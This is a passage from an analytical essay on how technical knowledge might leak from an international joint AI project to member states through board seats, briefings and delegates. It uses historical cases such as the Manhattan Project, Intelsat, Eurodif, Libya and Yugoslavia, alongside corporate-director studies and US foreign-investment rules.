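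A joint project could make this less likely by agreeing in advance which subjects its engineers may discuss freely, and by having someone at each briefing who is authorized to approve answers on other subjects. That person would need to be an engineer, because a lawyer at the Beijing meeting would have had no obvious reason to object when a reviewer asked why one line on a chart was flat.

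## What board deliberations reveal

Board members hear less technical detail than people who attend briefings, but more of the reasons behind the largest decisions. An engineer at a briefing can decline to say why the project dropped a method, but managers will find it harder to withhold that explanation from a board they are asking to pay for the replacement.

The table lists the items that would probably reach the board of a joint AI project and what a delegate could take home from each. "Neither" means that the delegate would gain neither compact insight nor skill.

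| Item | What the delegate would hear | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | How spending divides between chips, data, staff and experiments | Compact insight, if the categories are narrow |
| Approval of a large run | Size, dates, expected performance, main changes since the last run | Compact insight, and a little skill once the result is in |
| Delay | A late delivery of chips, or a technical fault | Neither for the delivery, compact insight for the fault |
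| Failed run | What failed, at what scale and at what cost | Compact insight |
| Safety incident | What the model did and how staff responded | Neither, unless managers trace it to a training method |
| Choice between research directions | Which methods the project will keep or drop, and why | Compact insight |
| Appointments, pay and lawsuits | Names, sums and legal advice | Neither, though the names would help a recruiter |

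Compact insight dominates the list because managers have to put their reasons into words before a board can vote on them.

The skill a governor could acquire is judging which training runs to fund, but board meetings provide little practice. If the board approves three large runs a year, a governor who serves for four years sees twelve decisions. By comparison, Dennis estimates that training an American weapons designer takes roughly ten years. Each run also combines many changes, so a governor who sees a good result can't tell which change caused it. He might learn which managers' forecasts to trust, but those managers don't work for his own country's laboratory.

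### An invented agenda item

Suppose a board paper recommends that the project stop work on method A, which failed in larger models, and double the compute for method B. A laboratory in the delegate's country has been considering A, B and two other methods, C and D. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that exactly one of the four works, that all seem equally likely, and that each test takes a month and costs $10 million. If the laboratory tests them one after another until it finds the one that works, it needs on average

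(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 tests.

Once the delegate reports that A failed, three candidates remain and the average falls to 2. The news about B is worth slightly more. If the doubled budget persuades the laboratory that B has a 70% chance of being right, and C and D 15% each, it will start with B and expect to need

0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.45 tests.

One agenda item has saved the laboratory about a month and $10.5 million, and the delegate only had to remember two names.

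The laboratory could also draw the wrong lesson from the decision, as it might have from Hugging Face's trouble with Muon. The host might have dropped A because of a bug, or because the one engineer who understood it had resigned, and a delegate who hears only the decision can't tell why.

A host could hide the methods behind code names, but the board would then be moving money between them without knowing what they were. A delegate could fairly ask whether B was more dangerous than A, and managers couldn't answer without describing both.

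A delegate would learn almost as much from board deliberations without a vote. In the modern proposal based on Intelsat, a typical ally, with less than 2% of the votes, would hear the same discussion as the United States, and so would a silent observer.

### Britain's committee seat and its scientists

Britain had both a governing role and a working role in the Manhattan Project. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive and signed by Roosevelt and Churchill in August 1943, created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The British members were Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin, a member of parliament. The committee was to agree the programme of work, keep every part of the project under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement.

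The agreement gave committee members and their immediate technical advisers "complete interchange of information and ideas on all sections of the project". Scientists could exchange information freely only with people in the same section of the field, so the committee's members, including a field marshal, were formally entitled to know more than most of the physicists. The two sides would make separate arrangements for the design and operation of large plants as needed, subject to the committee's approval.

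The physicists, however, were doing the work. Nineteen British scientists went to Los Alamos, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. One of them, Rudolf Peierls, took responsibility for research on implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb. James Tuck helped develop its explosive lenses. William Penney calculated the detonation height for the attacks on Japan and helped predict the blast damage, according to a historian at the laboratory. Historians still argue about how much the British contributed. *Crucial?* (2022) quotes one assessment that their technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil", but comments that few of those involved would have agreed. Even a scientist who contributed little could learn a great deal by working there.

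The Americans kept the British away from the plutonium plants at Hanford, which mattered more after the war, when Britain decided to make its own plutonium. Most British scientists had left Los Alamos by 1946, but Britain still had its seat on the committee. That April the British members complained that they were not getting the information their programme needed. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the exchange that followed. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, argued that Britain was entitled to help because it had given up atomic work at home during the war. President Truman replied that the promise of "full and effective cooperation" he had signed five months earlier covered basic science, not the design of plants.

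Later that year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade officials to share most nuclear information with other countries. Dennis says the Act cut Britain off from its American sources, but judging from the argument in the committee, Britain seems to have lost much of that information before the Act passed. The committee survived, and a new arrangement in January 1948 let the countries exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as their laws allowed. Arneson acknowledges that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted.

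Britain did better out of the committee's other business, uranium ore. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally, and Britain built up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations in late 1947 partly to gain access to this stockpile. Britain could bargain with the ore its committee seat had secured, but it still did not obtain the plant designs.

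Penney led the team that designed the British bomb, which exploded off the Australian coast in October 1952. It was a plutonium implosion device, like those his colleagues had worked on at Los Alamos, but Dennis argues that the British still had to reinvent much of the tacit knowledge. They had trouble assembling the weapon in flight, as the Americans had done during the war, and feared that it might arm itself, so they developed a slightly different device. Britain could draw on a wartime laboratory in Montreal for the plutonium, since its scientists had worked there with Canadian and French colleagues on reactors and chemistry. Its engineers still had to design the production reactors largely by themselves, and they used air to cool them, where the Americans had used water.

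Britain was strongest in the areas where its people had done the work and weakest in those they had been shut out of, regardless of what the committee members had a right to know. But the case doesn't fully separate the effects of working on the project from those of sitting on the committee, because Britain did both until the war ended. James Chadwick led the scientific mission and also advised the British committee members, so he learned in both ways. The best test is the postwar period, when Britain still had its seat but no longer had its scientists on the project, and could not get what it asked for. However, the Americans had by then become much less willing to share, so a seat on a friendlier committee might have brought more.

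It is also hard to know which compact insights the committee members picked up, because most of those insights soon lost their value. In 1944 a member could have told London which ways of making a bomb the Americans thought most promising. By the end of August 1945, two bombs had exploded over Japan and the US government had published an official account of the project.

### Intelsat and Eurodif

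Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The Americans probably had to explain themselves quite often, since allies who are asked to agree will want reasons even if they could be outvoted.

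Members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. But an American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites, so a European engineer could read the data without getting any experience building one. Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment when their firms could match the best price and quality, and those contracts may have taught European engineers more than the votes or the data did.

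The United States worried about where this knowledge would go, partly because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. Forethought notes that American export controls made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. In 1965 the Johnson administration decided to withhold help from foreign communications satellites that would compete with Intelsat.

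Several members built or bought such systems anyway. France and West Germany developed the Symphonie satellite. The Americans launched it in 1974 on condition that they did not use it commercially, which strengthened the European case for an independent launcher, later Ariane. Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and from regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s.

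Intelsat membership does not explain all of this. European governments already had a joint space research organisation in the 1960s, and a country could own a satellite system without knowing how to make one. Indonesia, for example, bought its first Palapa satellites from Hughes. The clearest lesson for a host is that members who learn a technology, or come to depend on it, may want their own version. American negotiators expected this, accepted that their allies would catch up, and tried to keep the favourable interim terms for as long as possible. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT.

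Iran's stake in Eurodif, by contrast, did not entitle it to the enrichment technology. Eurodif was a French-led European company that enriched uranium for power stations. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government acquired an indirect stake of about 10% through a joint holding company with France, and lent about $1 billion towards the plant. The stake entitled Iran to a share of the enriched uranium. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the contract and the loan. They settled in 1991, and Iran kept its stake but never received the uranium.

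When Iran enriched uranium itself, it used centrifuges based on designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Eurodif used a different process, gaseous diffusion, so even a well-informed shareholder would have learned little about centrifuges. Khan had learned about them as an employee. Dennis cites news reports that Pakistan's knowledge of enrichment came from his work at Urenco, another European enrichment consortium. Khan took documents as well as experience, so his case, like Britain's, does not show how much experience alone can transfer. But he brought Pakistan a technology that Iran had not obtained through its large investment in Eurodif.

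Intelsat and Eurodif are both poor comparisons for a delegate who attends board meetings but sees no papers. Intelsat gave its members more access than that, and Eurodif mainly shows that a contract can grant ownership without access to the technology, at least when the owner has no people in the plant.

### Directors who sit on two boards

Companies provide much larger samples. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025) reports that in the early 2010s nearly 85% of the 1,500 large American companies in one share index shared at least one director with another. If board meetings pass on useful knowledge, the research of companies that share a director should become more similar.

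Similar companies may be more likely to want the same director, which makes it hard to isolate the director's effect. Mark Chen and three colleagues describe a way around this in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Boards Lead to Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Innovation* (2023). American public companies hold an annual shareholder meeting that directors must attend, usually between mid-April and mid-June and at about the same time every year. If two companies' meetings clash, nobody can easily serve on both boards. These clashes have no obvious connection to either company's research, so the researchers could use them to estimate what a shared director changes.

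The study covered nearly 500,000 pairs of companies from 2003 to 2019. When two companies shared a director, one company's new patents were more likely to cite the other's or to resemble them in wording. The number and quality of its patents also responded more strongly to the other company's patenting. The effect was significantly weaker when outsiders dominated either board, which fits the theory that managers tell such boards less. It was also weaker for directors who held more than three board seats, and stronger for younger directors.

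Cabezon and Hoberg (2026), in *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, studied directors shared between competitors, which is closer to the case of a state with its own AI laboratory. Of the 4,260 companies they studied from 1990 to 2019, 18.3% had a director who also sat on the board of a direct competitor. For each company, they measured what share of the possible pairs among its close competitors had a director in common. Where that share was higher, companies' products became more alike, profits and valuations fell, and research spending rose without producing better patents.

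They also searched annual reports for 699 technologies. A company was more likely to mention a technology if its direct competitors had mentioned it the year before, and this effect was stronger where competitors shared more directors. It was stronger still where the law had begun to let companies waive the rule that stops directors from taking business opportunities that belong to the company. Nine states made this change, starting with Delaware in 2000. If shared directors had merely been a sign of similar companies, the change should have made little difference.

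There is good evidence that information leaks between companies through shared directors. In their 2023 draft, Cabezon and Hoberg link shared directors among a company's competitors to more similar products, a result significant at the 1% level, and to lower profits and valuations, significant at the 5% level. But a typical company had shared directors among only 1.2% of the possible pairs of its close competitors, and the researchers could not observe what anybody said in a boardroom. Patents and annual reports also record explicit knowledge. A director might pass on only a compact insight, such as that another company was investing in a certain technology, and the engineers at the company that heard it could work out how to build it themselves. Neither study shows that directors pass on engineering skill.

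The draft gives the example of Eric Schmidt, who ran Google while he sat on Apple's board. In 2008 Steve Jobs accused him of helping Google develop phones that resembled the iPhone. The accusation doesn't prove that he did, but a director in his position could have learned that Apple was betting on a certain kind of phone without learning how to make one.

Companies put up with this because they may gain more than they lose. Cabezon and Hoberg set out a model with four competitors and two technologies, each of which two of the companies have discovered. A is the highest price that any customer would pay, c is the cost of making one unit, and d is the cost of turning a technology into a product. A company's profit is then

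- (A − c)²/9 − d if nobody shares a director,
- 2(A − c)²/25 − 2d if all four are connected and use both technologies,
- (A − c)²/25 − d if the other three are connected and it stays out.

Leaving development costs aside, a company in the network earns 72% of what it would earn if nobody leaked, and a company that stays out earns only 36%. Each company therefore joins, even though all of them would be better off without the network. A joint AI project has less of this mutual exchange, because most partners would have few training secrets to offer the host. The host's reasons for accepting a leak would therefore have to be money, political support or access to the chip supply chain.

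Some economists argue that a director shared by two companies, who knows both firms' plans, can also steer each away from research the other is already doing. A delegate could similarly help his country's laboratory avoid duplicate work by telling it which problems the host would soon solve and perhaps share.

A delegate probably leaks less than the average shared director, who often has years of experience in the industry. Chen and colleagues' finding about outsiders suggests the same, since a joint project's board would consist mostly of outsiders. If managers respond by telling the board less, the secrets will be safer, but the partners will have less information to base their oversight on.

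### When a board seat triggers a review

American law treats a board seat as a possible way for foreign investors to gain access to a company's technology, even when the seat gives them no control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Congress widened the committee's powers in 2018, and the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* implemented the change in 2020.

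The committee can now review even a small stake in an American business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, three kinds of right bring the investment within its reach:

- access to material nonpublic technical information,
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone to a seat,
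- involvement in important decisions about matters such as developing or releasing critical technologies, other than by voting shares.

Any one of these rights is enough to allow a review. In one example in the regulations, an investor with 13% of the votes and one of seven board seats does not control the company. If that company made a critical technology, the board seat alone would still allow a review. According to an example in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, an investor may sit on an investment fund's advisory board without triggering a review, as long as the position gives the investor no technical information, board rights or say in the company's decisions.

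The definition of technical information is narrower than a cautious AI developer might want. For critical technologies, according to the text on FindLaw, it covers unpublished information needed to design, develop, test or make the technology, but not financial information about a company's performance. In one example, a company agrees to tell a foreign fund when it has completed a prototype, without any technical details, and this notice does not count as technical information. Yet the news that a prototype worked was very useful to the Soviet bomb project, as a budget that doubles the compute for method B may be to an AI laboratory.

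The separate rule for board seats largely fills this gap because it applies regardless of what the director hears. Lawyers drafting rules for a joint project could sensibly copy it by treating a board or observer seat as access to compact insights, without trying to list those insights in advance.

The rule does not apply to minority investments by the governments of "excepted foreign states", which in early 2023 were Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The list did not include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany, the other four allies that Forethought would invite to found a joint project. It is also uncertain how much frontier AI the rule covers, because the definition of critical technologies depends heavily on export controls, and how these apply to AI know-how is unclear.

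### What the remedies cost a partner

The US government often allows foreign ownership on conditions. The most developed set applies to companies with foreign owners that do classified work. Officials call the problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). *Mitigation Agreements*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that supervises these companies, describes several arrangements. The table applies them to a partner state that wants to oversee a joint AI project.

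| Remedy | What the partner keeps | What it loses as an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution, for a stake too small to elect a director | Its shares | It has no seat to lose, but hears no discussion |
| Security control agreement, for a minority owner with a seat | A director with a voice in business matters | Discussion of classified and export-controlled work |
| Special security agreement, for an owner with effective control | The same | The same discussion, and control of the board |
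| Proxy agreement or voting trust, for an owner with effective control | Approval of a sale, merger, dissolution or similar step | Its directors and nearly all influence over operations |
| Visit controls, as part of these agreements | Visits that the company's security committee approves | Surprise, and much informal contact with staff |

The two security agreements look like a good compromise because the foreign owner keeps its board seat. The company adds outside directors, who are American citizens with security clearances. Under a special security agreement, they must outnumber the owner's directors, according to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association. Outside directors and cleared managers form a separate committee for classified and export-controlled matters, and the owner's directors don't sit on it.

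A foreign owner of an ordinary arms company can judge sales, costs and strategy without hearing about classified designs. In a frontier AI project, however, the separate committee that handles sensitive information might take over the decisions that a partner joined to oversee. The committee would probably hear why a training run was safe enough to start and which training method had caused an incident. The partner's director would see only the budget, perhaps with some lines merged to hide sensitive details.

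Outside directors are also a poor substitute for the partner's own directors. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* requires them to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, consistent with the national security concerns of the United States. They might notice if managers were hiding a dangerous result, but the partner could hardly rely on them to object if the American government wanted to rush a training run.

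A proxy board goes much further, because three American citizens with no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner take over the owner's votes and run the business independently. Under a voting trust, they also hold the legal title to the shares. Neither arrangement places special limits on the company's access to secrets, since the foreign owner no longer has a director who could overhear them. A partner state in the foreign owner's position could block the project's merger with another company but not a training run it thought reckless.

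Visit controls are milder. According to *Visitation Plan*, an archived page from DSS, the agency's predecessor, many agreements require seven days' notice so that the outside directors or proxy holders can approve a visit. That is plenty of time to finish a test or move a run to another hall. An engineer who expects visitors will also be more careful about what she says, which protects the host's methods and makes it less likely that anyone will mention a problem the managers have played down.

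These conditions may soon apply to more companies. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) discusses a Pentagon proposal to implement a law on foreign ownership of defence contractors. The law allows officials to extend the requirements to commercial products and services when a contract poses a security risk. An AI developer partly owned by allied governments could be subject to them if it sold its models to the Pentagon.

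A joint project could adapt the role of outside director to serve both the host and its partners. The partners might jointly choose two specialists, of the kind the project might also send on site visits, and the host would vet them. These directors would sit on the closed committee, hear why the project had dropped method A, and vote on the next run. They would tell the partner governments how they had voted and whether the safety case was sound, but not which methods they had heard about. This would keep most compact insights away from the partners' laboratories, as long as neither director later went to work for one. The partner governments would have to accept the directors' verdict without seeing the evidence, which would be hardest when the two disagreed.

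## What a receiving state needs to use what it learns

Suppose a delegate returns from a board meeting with the news that the host has dropped method A. An engineer who has spent months trying to make method A work will see immediately what this means for her plans and will want to know how large the failed models were. If the ministry has no laboratory to consult, its officials will only record the news.

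The engineer has absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (*Absorptive Capacity*, 1990) defined as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood the concepts behind the commands. A state that wants to train AI models also needs chips, because its engineers can't use most of what they learn without them.

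Firms acquire much of their absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is hard to learn, and would add nothing if anybody could use that knowledge without expertise. Using a published learning rate takes little expertise. Advice on when to worry about a loss spike is much harder to use, because it means little to somebody who has never watched a training run.

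A delegate is what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, someone who follows developments outside an organisation and translates them for colleagues. The colleagues need enough background to understand the translation. In a fast-moving field it is also hard to predict who could use a given piece of news, so an organisation does better to expose many people to outside developments than to rely on one gatekeeper. A joint AI project would probably admit one or two delegates from each state and forbid them to discuss much of what they heard. A delegate willing to break this rule would still have to guess which engineer at home needed to know about a particular method. Kurchatov could pass information to the right people in the Soviet bomb project because he ran its scientific work and knew what everybody was doing.

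### Whether nuclear assistance helped

Besides inspecting its members, the IAEA helps them with civil nuclear technology in return for their agreement not to seek nuclear weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) used data on these technical cooperation projects since 1972 and found that states were more likely to pursue weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining and enriching uranium to reprocessing spent fuel. The association was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Brown and Kaplow argue that such help makes a weapons programme cheaper, so more governments decide to start one.

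However, a government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the same association could appear even if the help changed nobody's mind. The outcome is also a decision to pursue weapons, which a government can make without being able to build them. The result is therefore better evidence that help encourages states to pursue weapons than that they learn much from it.

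The political scientist Nicholas Miller reached a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that states with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely than other states to pursue weapons or, when they did pursue them, to succeed. Miller accepts that a power programme improves a state's technical ability, but thinks political effects offset this, because foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors closely and a state with a power programme has more to lose from sanctions.

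The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argued in a chapter called "Stop Helping Me" that assistance can slow a nuclear weapons programme. He found that states that built the bomb without help took less time than those that received help, and suggested that help can keep a recipient from developing its own tacit knowledge. But he counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted. A review of the book containing the chapter, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, raises the serious objection that these programmes drew on wartime espionage or participation in the Allied project.

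Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, mentions a similar result by Philipp Bleek. Some of Bleek's statistical models linked civil assistance to a lower chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, but he suspected that a factor missing from the models explained the link. That factor may be capability, since capable states can manage without help and so ask for less of it.

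### Yugoslavia's scientists

Hymans' own study is of Yugoslavia, which seemed able to make good use of assistance. Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's nuclear programme, toured its institutes in 1952 and got the impression that they lacked only money. Money and foreign help soon followed. The Soviet Union and the United States both supplied research reactors, and the Americans also provided $150,000 worth of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Norway trained Yugoslav staff in reprocessing, and they extracted their first small quantities of plutonium in 1966. President Tito ordered a weapons project in 1974, but it made little progress and ended in 1987.

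By 1974 Yugoslavia's nuclear programme had been declining for years, partly because it had lost some of its best people. In the 1950s, 440 Yugoslav scientists trained abroad. Most came home, but many of the most talented stayed in the West. One physicist who left in 1955 recalled that he had wanted to return, until he noticed that few of those who did got leading jobs or a chance to use what they had learned. Another joked that the government should have let returnees work only if they could prove a respectable foreign institution had offered them a job.

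Hymans thinks the programme failed mainly because of bad management, and that foreign ties sped up its decline. Scientists with contacts abroad could leave more easily, and were harder for the government to silence if they stayed and complained. He expects this effect to be strongest in badly run programmes, and weaker in countries as large as China and India, which can lose some scientists and still have enough.

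A small state in a joint AI project could face the same problem. It would learn most from briefings if it sent one of its few experienced engineers, but those are also the people the host's companies would most want to hire. Meta has reportedly offered leading researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and a ministry can't expect to outbid companies that make such offers.

### Libya's unopened boxes

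Libya bought a lot of nuclear equipment but had very few people who could use it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Nuclear Overview* describes a uranium conversion plant that arrived in modules in 1986 and stayed in storage until 1998. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya from the 1980s until 1992 without producing a working one. In 1997 A. Q. Khan's network supplied 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in October 2000 the Libyans successfully tested one. By the end of 2002 they had fully assembled only a group of nine, although they had ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type.

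Khan also supplied drawings for a nuclear weapon. Libya later told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to evaluate them and would have had to ask the supplier for help. Libya wanted sanctions lifted, so it had a reason to look harmless, but independent research makes its claim easier to believe.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used archives and fieldwork to reconstruct Libya's nuclear programme. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she says that Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and that the government couldn't simply dismiss them because it had so few. Technicians left some equipment in its packaging for fear the unsteady electricity supply would break it. They couldn't filter the cooling water for their Soviet reactor, so sand clogged the pipes. She blames this largely on Gaddafi, who had dismantled most of the institutions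 a government needs to plan and check a complicated project.

Weak absorptive capacity explains only part of Libya's failure. According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer also argued in a talk that neither Gaddafi nor Saddam Hussein made the bomb his top priority. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, while centrifuge parts were still arriving, so nobody knows how far it might have got. Dennis doubts that even a complete set of machines would have been enough, because Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to assemble a weapon.

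The nuclear findings are compatible with each other if assistance mainly helped states that could already run a large technical project. Assistance could make a bomb cheaper for those states while doing little for Libya and drawing scientists away from Yugoslavia.

### Three kinds of receiving state

States that might want to learn from a joint AI project differ in skill and equipment. The table shows what would help each kind of state most.

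| The state has | Most useful knowledge | Most likely channel | What would still hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong laboratories, limited chips | Which methods fail or keep working in very large runs | Board deliberations, probably second-hand | Chips |
| Many chips, few experienced teams | How to choose trials and diagnose a faulty run | Repeated visits to engineers running small trials | People who have seen large runs through |
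| Neither | What models can do, cost and put at risk | Technical briefings | Staff, chips and money |

China has strong laboratories, but the United States has restricted Chinese access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022. In early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, about three months behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the company claims the model's performance rivals that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

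Engineers at these companies could use almost any hint, but they would gain most from the results of experiments they can't easily run themselves. Suppose a fair test of a new method takes 10^24 FLOP. A developer that can use 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments would need a thousandth of its compute budget for the test, while a developer with a tenth as many chips would need a hundredth. News that the method fails would save the smaller developer ten times as large a share of its budget. News of a success might be less useful, because some methods help only in runs too large for the smaller developer's chips.

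China would not have a seat in either Forethought's or Belfield's design, so it would have to get the news from a spy or another country's delegate. The names of two methods would probably reach China this way, but the host's reasons for choosing between them might not, especially if the delegate had not understood those reasons.

Gulf governments have been buying large numbers of AI chips, but some have few people who have trained a large model. The United Arab Emirates has more experience, having published its own open-weight models. A joint project could also leave states with chips but little experience. Under Forethought's plan, for example, an ally might host a huge data centre while the project's contractor did all the training.

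Published recipes would help such a state train a mid-sized model, but its engineers would struggle when a large run went wrong in a way the recipes didn't describe. A list of methods that had failed for the host would help Moonshot more than it would help these engineers, because the engineers could afford to repeat the tests and might not know whether a failure on the host's model applied to their own. They would learn more from visiting the people who run the host's trials, as long as they ran trials at home between visits.

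They could also learn from their own mistakes. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a month of wasted training on 16,000 chips costs

16,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 ≈ $23 million.

A rich government could pay for several such months. The loss of time would matter more, because the frontier would keep moving.

The state could try to hire experienced people instead. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity quickly, because new technical staff take a long time to learn how their employer works. Meta's success within about nine months is some evidence against this, though its new hires joined colleagues who were already experienced. AI agents may weaken the argument further. They can already draw on the published literature and run trials around the clock, so a state with plenty of chips might need only a few experienced people to direct many agents.

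New Zealand, one of the founders in Forethought's plan, has almost no large clusters or experienced teams. It could do little with the host's training methods, but it could use a briefing on the next model's capabilities, for example to prepare its hospitals and banks for new kinds of cyberattack. A handful of officials who can read a test report might be enough for that. A host would have little reason to fear that such a state would build a rival model, though the state's delegate could still pass a compact insight to someone who can use it.

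### The rival that needs a hint least

The laboratory best able to use a hint is often close to finding the answer itself. A simple calculation shows how these two effects work against each other. Let s be a laboratory's skill, from 0 to 1, and suppose that s is also the chance that it can use a given hint. Suppose that without the hint it would need T × (1 − s) months to find the answer. The expected saving is then

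T × s × (1 − s).

If T is 24 months, a laboratory with a skill of 0.5 saves 6 months. A laboratory with a skill of 0.9 saves only about 2.2 months, because it would soon have found the answer anyway. One with a skill of 0.1 saves the same amount, because it would need far longer to find the answer but can rarely use the hint. These numbers are invented, and there is no reason to expect the real relationship to be so symmetrical. But people of middling skill, like the Glasgow physicists, will gain most whenever skill both helps people use a hint and brings them closer to finding the answer themselves.

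Governments with some technical expertise may not realise how useful more would be. Cohen and Levinthal point out that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to appreciate the value of having more. A government with a few good engineers could easily send a diplomat to the briefings instead and never find out what he missed.

The calculation also leaves out chips. A Chinese laboratory may have thought of method B long ago but never had the computing power to test it properly. It would then still need the hint, and its skill would make the hint easier to use. This is probably the most worrying case for a host, because the laboratory could act on the hint within weeks.

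The danger of a hint depends on more than how many months it saves the receiving state. Saving two months may matter a great deal if it lets a close rival catch up with the host, while saving six may hardly matter if the state is several years behind. A host that guards mainly against the delegates who learn the most could therefore overlook others who pose a greater danger.

### Learning under a training ban

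Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP for members' own training runs is about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so a member could still run a serious laboratory and keep its engineers in practice. They would lack experience only with the problems that appear in the largest runs.

A ban on all large training runs outside the project would damage a member's skills much more. Its delegate could hear about a new way to stop loss spikes, but nobody at home could test it in a run large enough for them to occur. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who suggested that learners who stop practising one type of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next. They also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because its staff stop recognising which news is important and rebuilding their expertise becomes more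 expensive. After five years of briefings under such a ban, a state could be less able to understand them than when it joined.

The briefings might still give it a faster start if it left the project. Suppose a remark would save the state m months if it could use it immediately, and that this saving halves every h months as methods change. If the state leaves t months after hearing the remark, it saves

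m × 2^(−t/h) months.

With m = 6 and h = 12, a remark from three months ago saves about 5 months, but one from three years ago saves less than a month. On these assumptions, most of what a departing state could use would come from its last year or so of membership. A host could stop technical briefings as soon as a member gave notice, but a government planning to leave would have good reason to ask its questions before giving notice.

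A ban could also make secrets last longer. Outside laboratories normally publish methods that eventually match the leaders' private ones, and a ban covering most of these laboratories would slow that process. The delay might be small, since Barnett estimates that many public innovations needed little compute.

Some knowledge would stay useful for longer than knowledge of a training method. Cohen and Levinthal count knowing who is good at what as part of absorptive capacity, and a delegate who had spent years with the host's engineers would know which of them to approach with a job offer. The state could also keep a small team in practice by running trials below the limit and doing post-training on open-weight models. That team would be much better able to use what the delegate had learned. The state would still need chips, and other members might use their kill switches to stop it from taking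 over the project's data centre on its territory.

The IAEA offers its members a similar exchange, giving them technical help in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Brown and Kaplow's result suggests that some of the help may make that promise easier to break. But *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, argues that research on such risks has overshadowed the ways nuclear supply has strengthened efforts to stop the spread of weapons. Miller's two political effects might also restrain a member of an AI project. Its partners would know where its data centres were and roughly what they could do. If its hospitals, banks and ministries relied on the project's models, it could lose access to those models long before it had trained a replacement.
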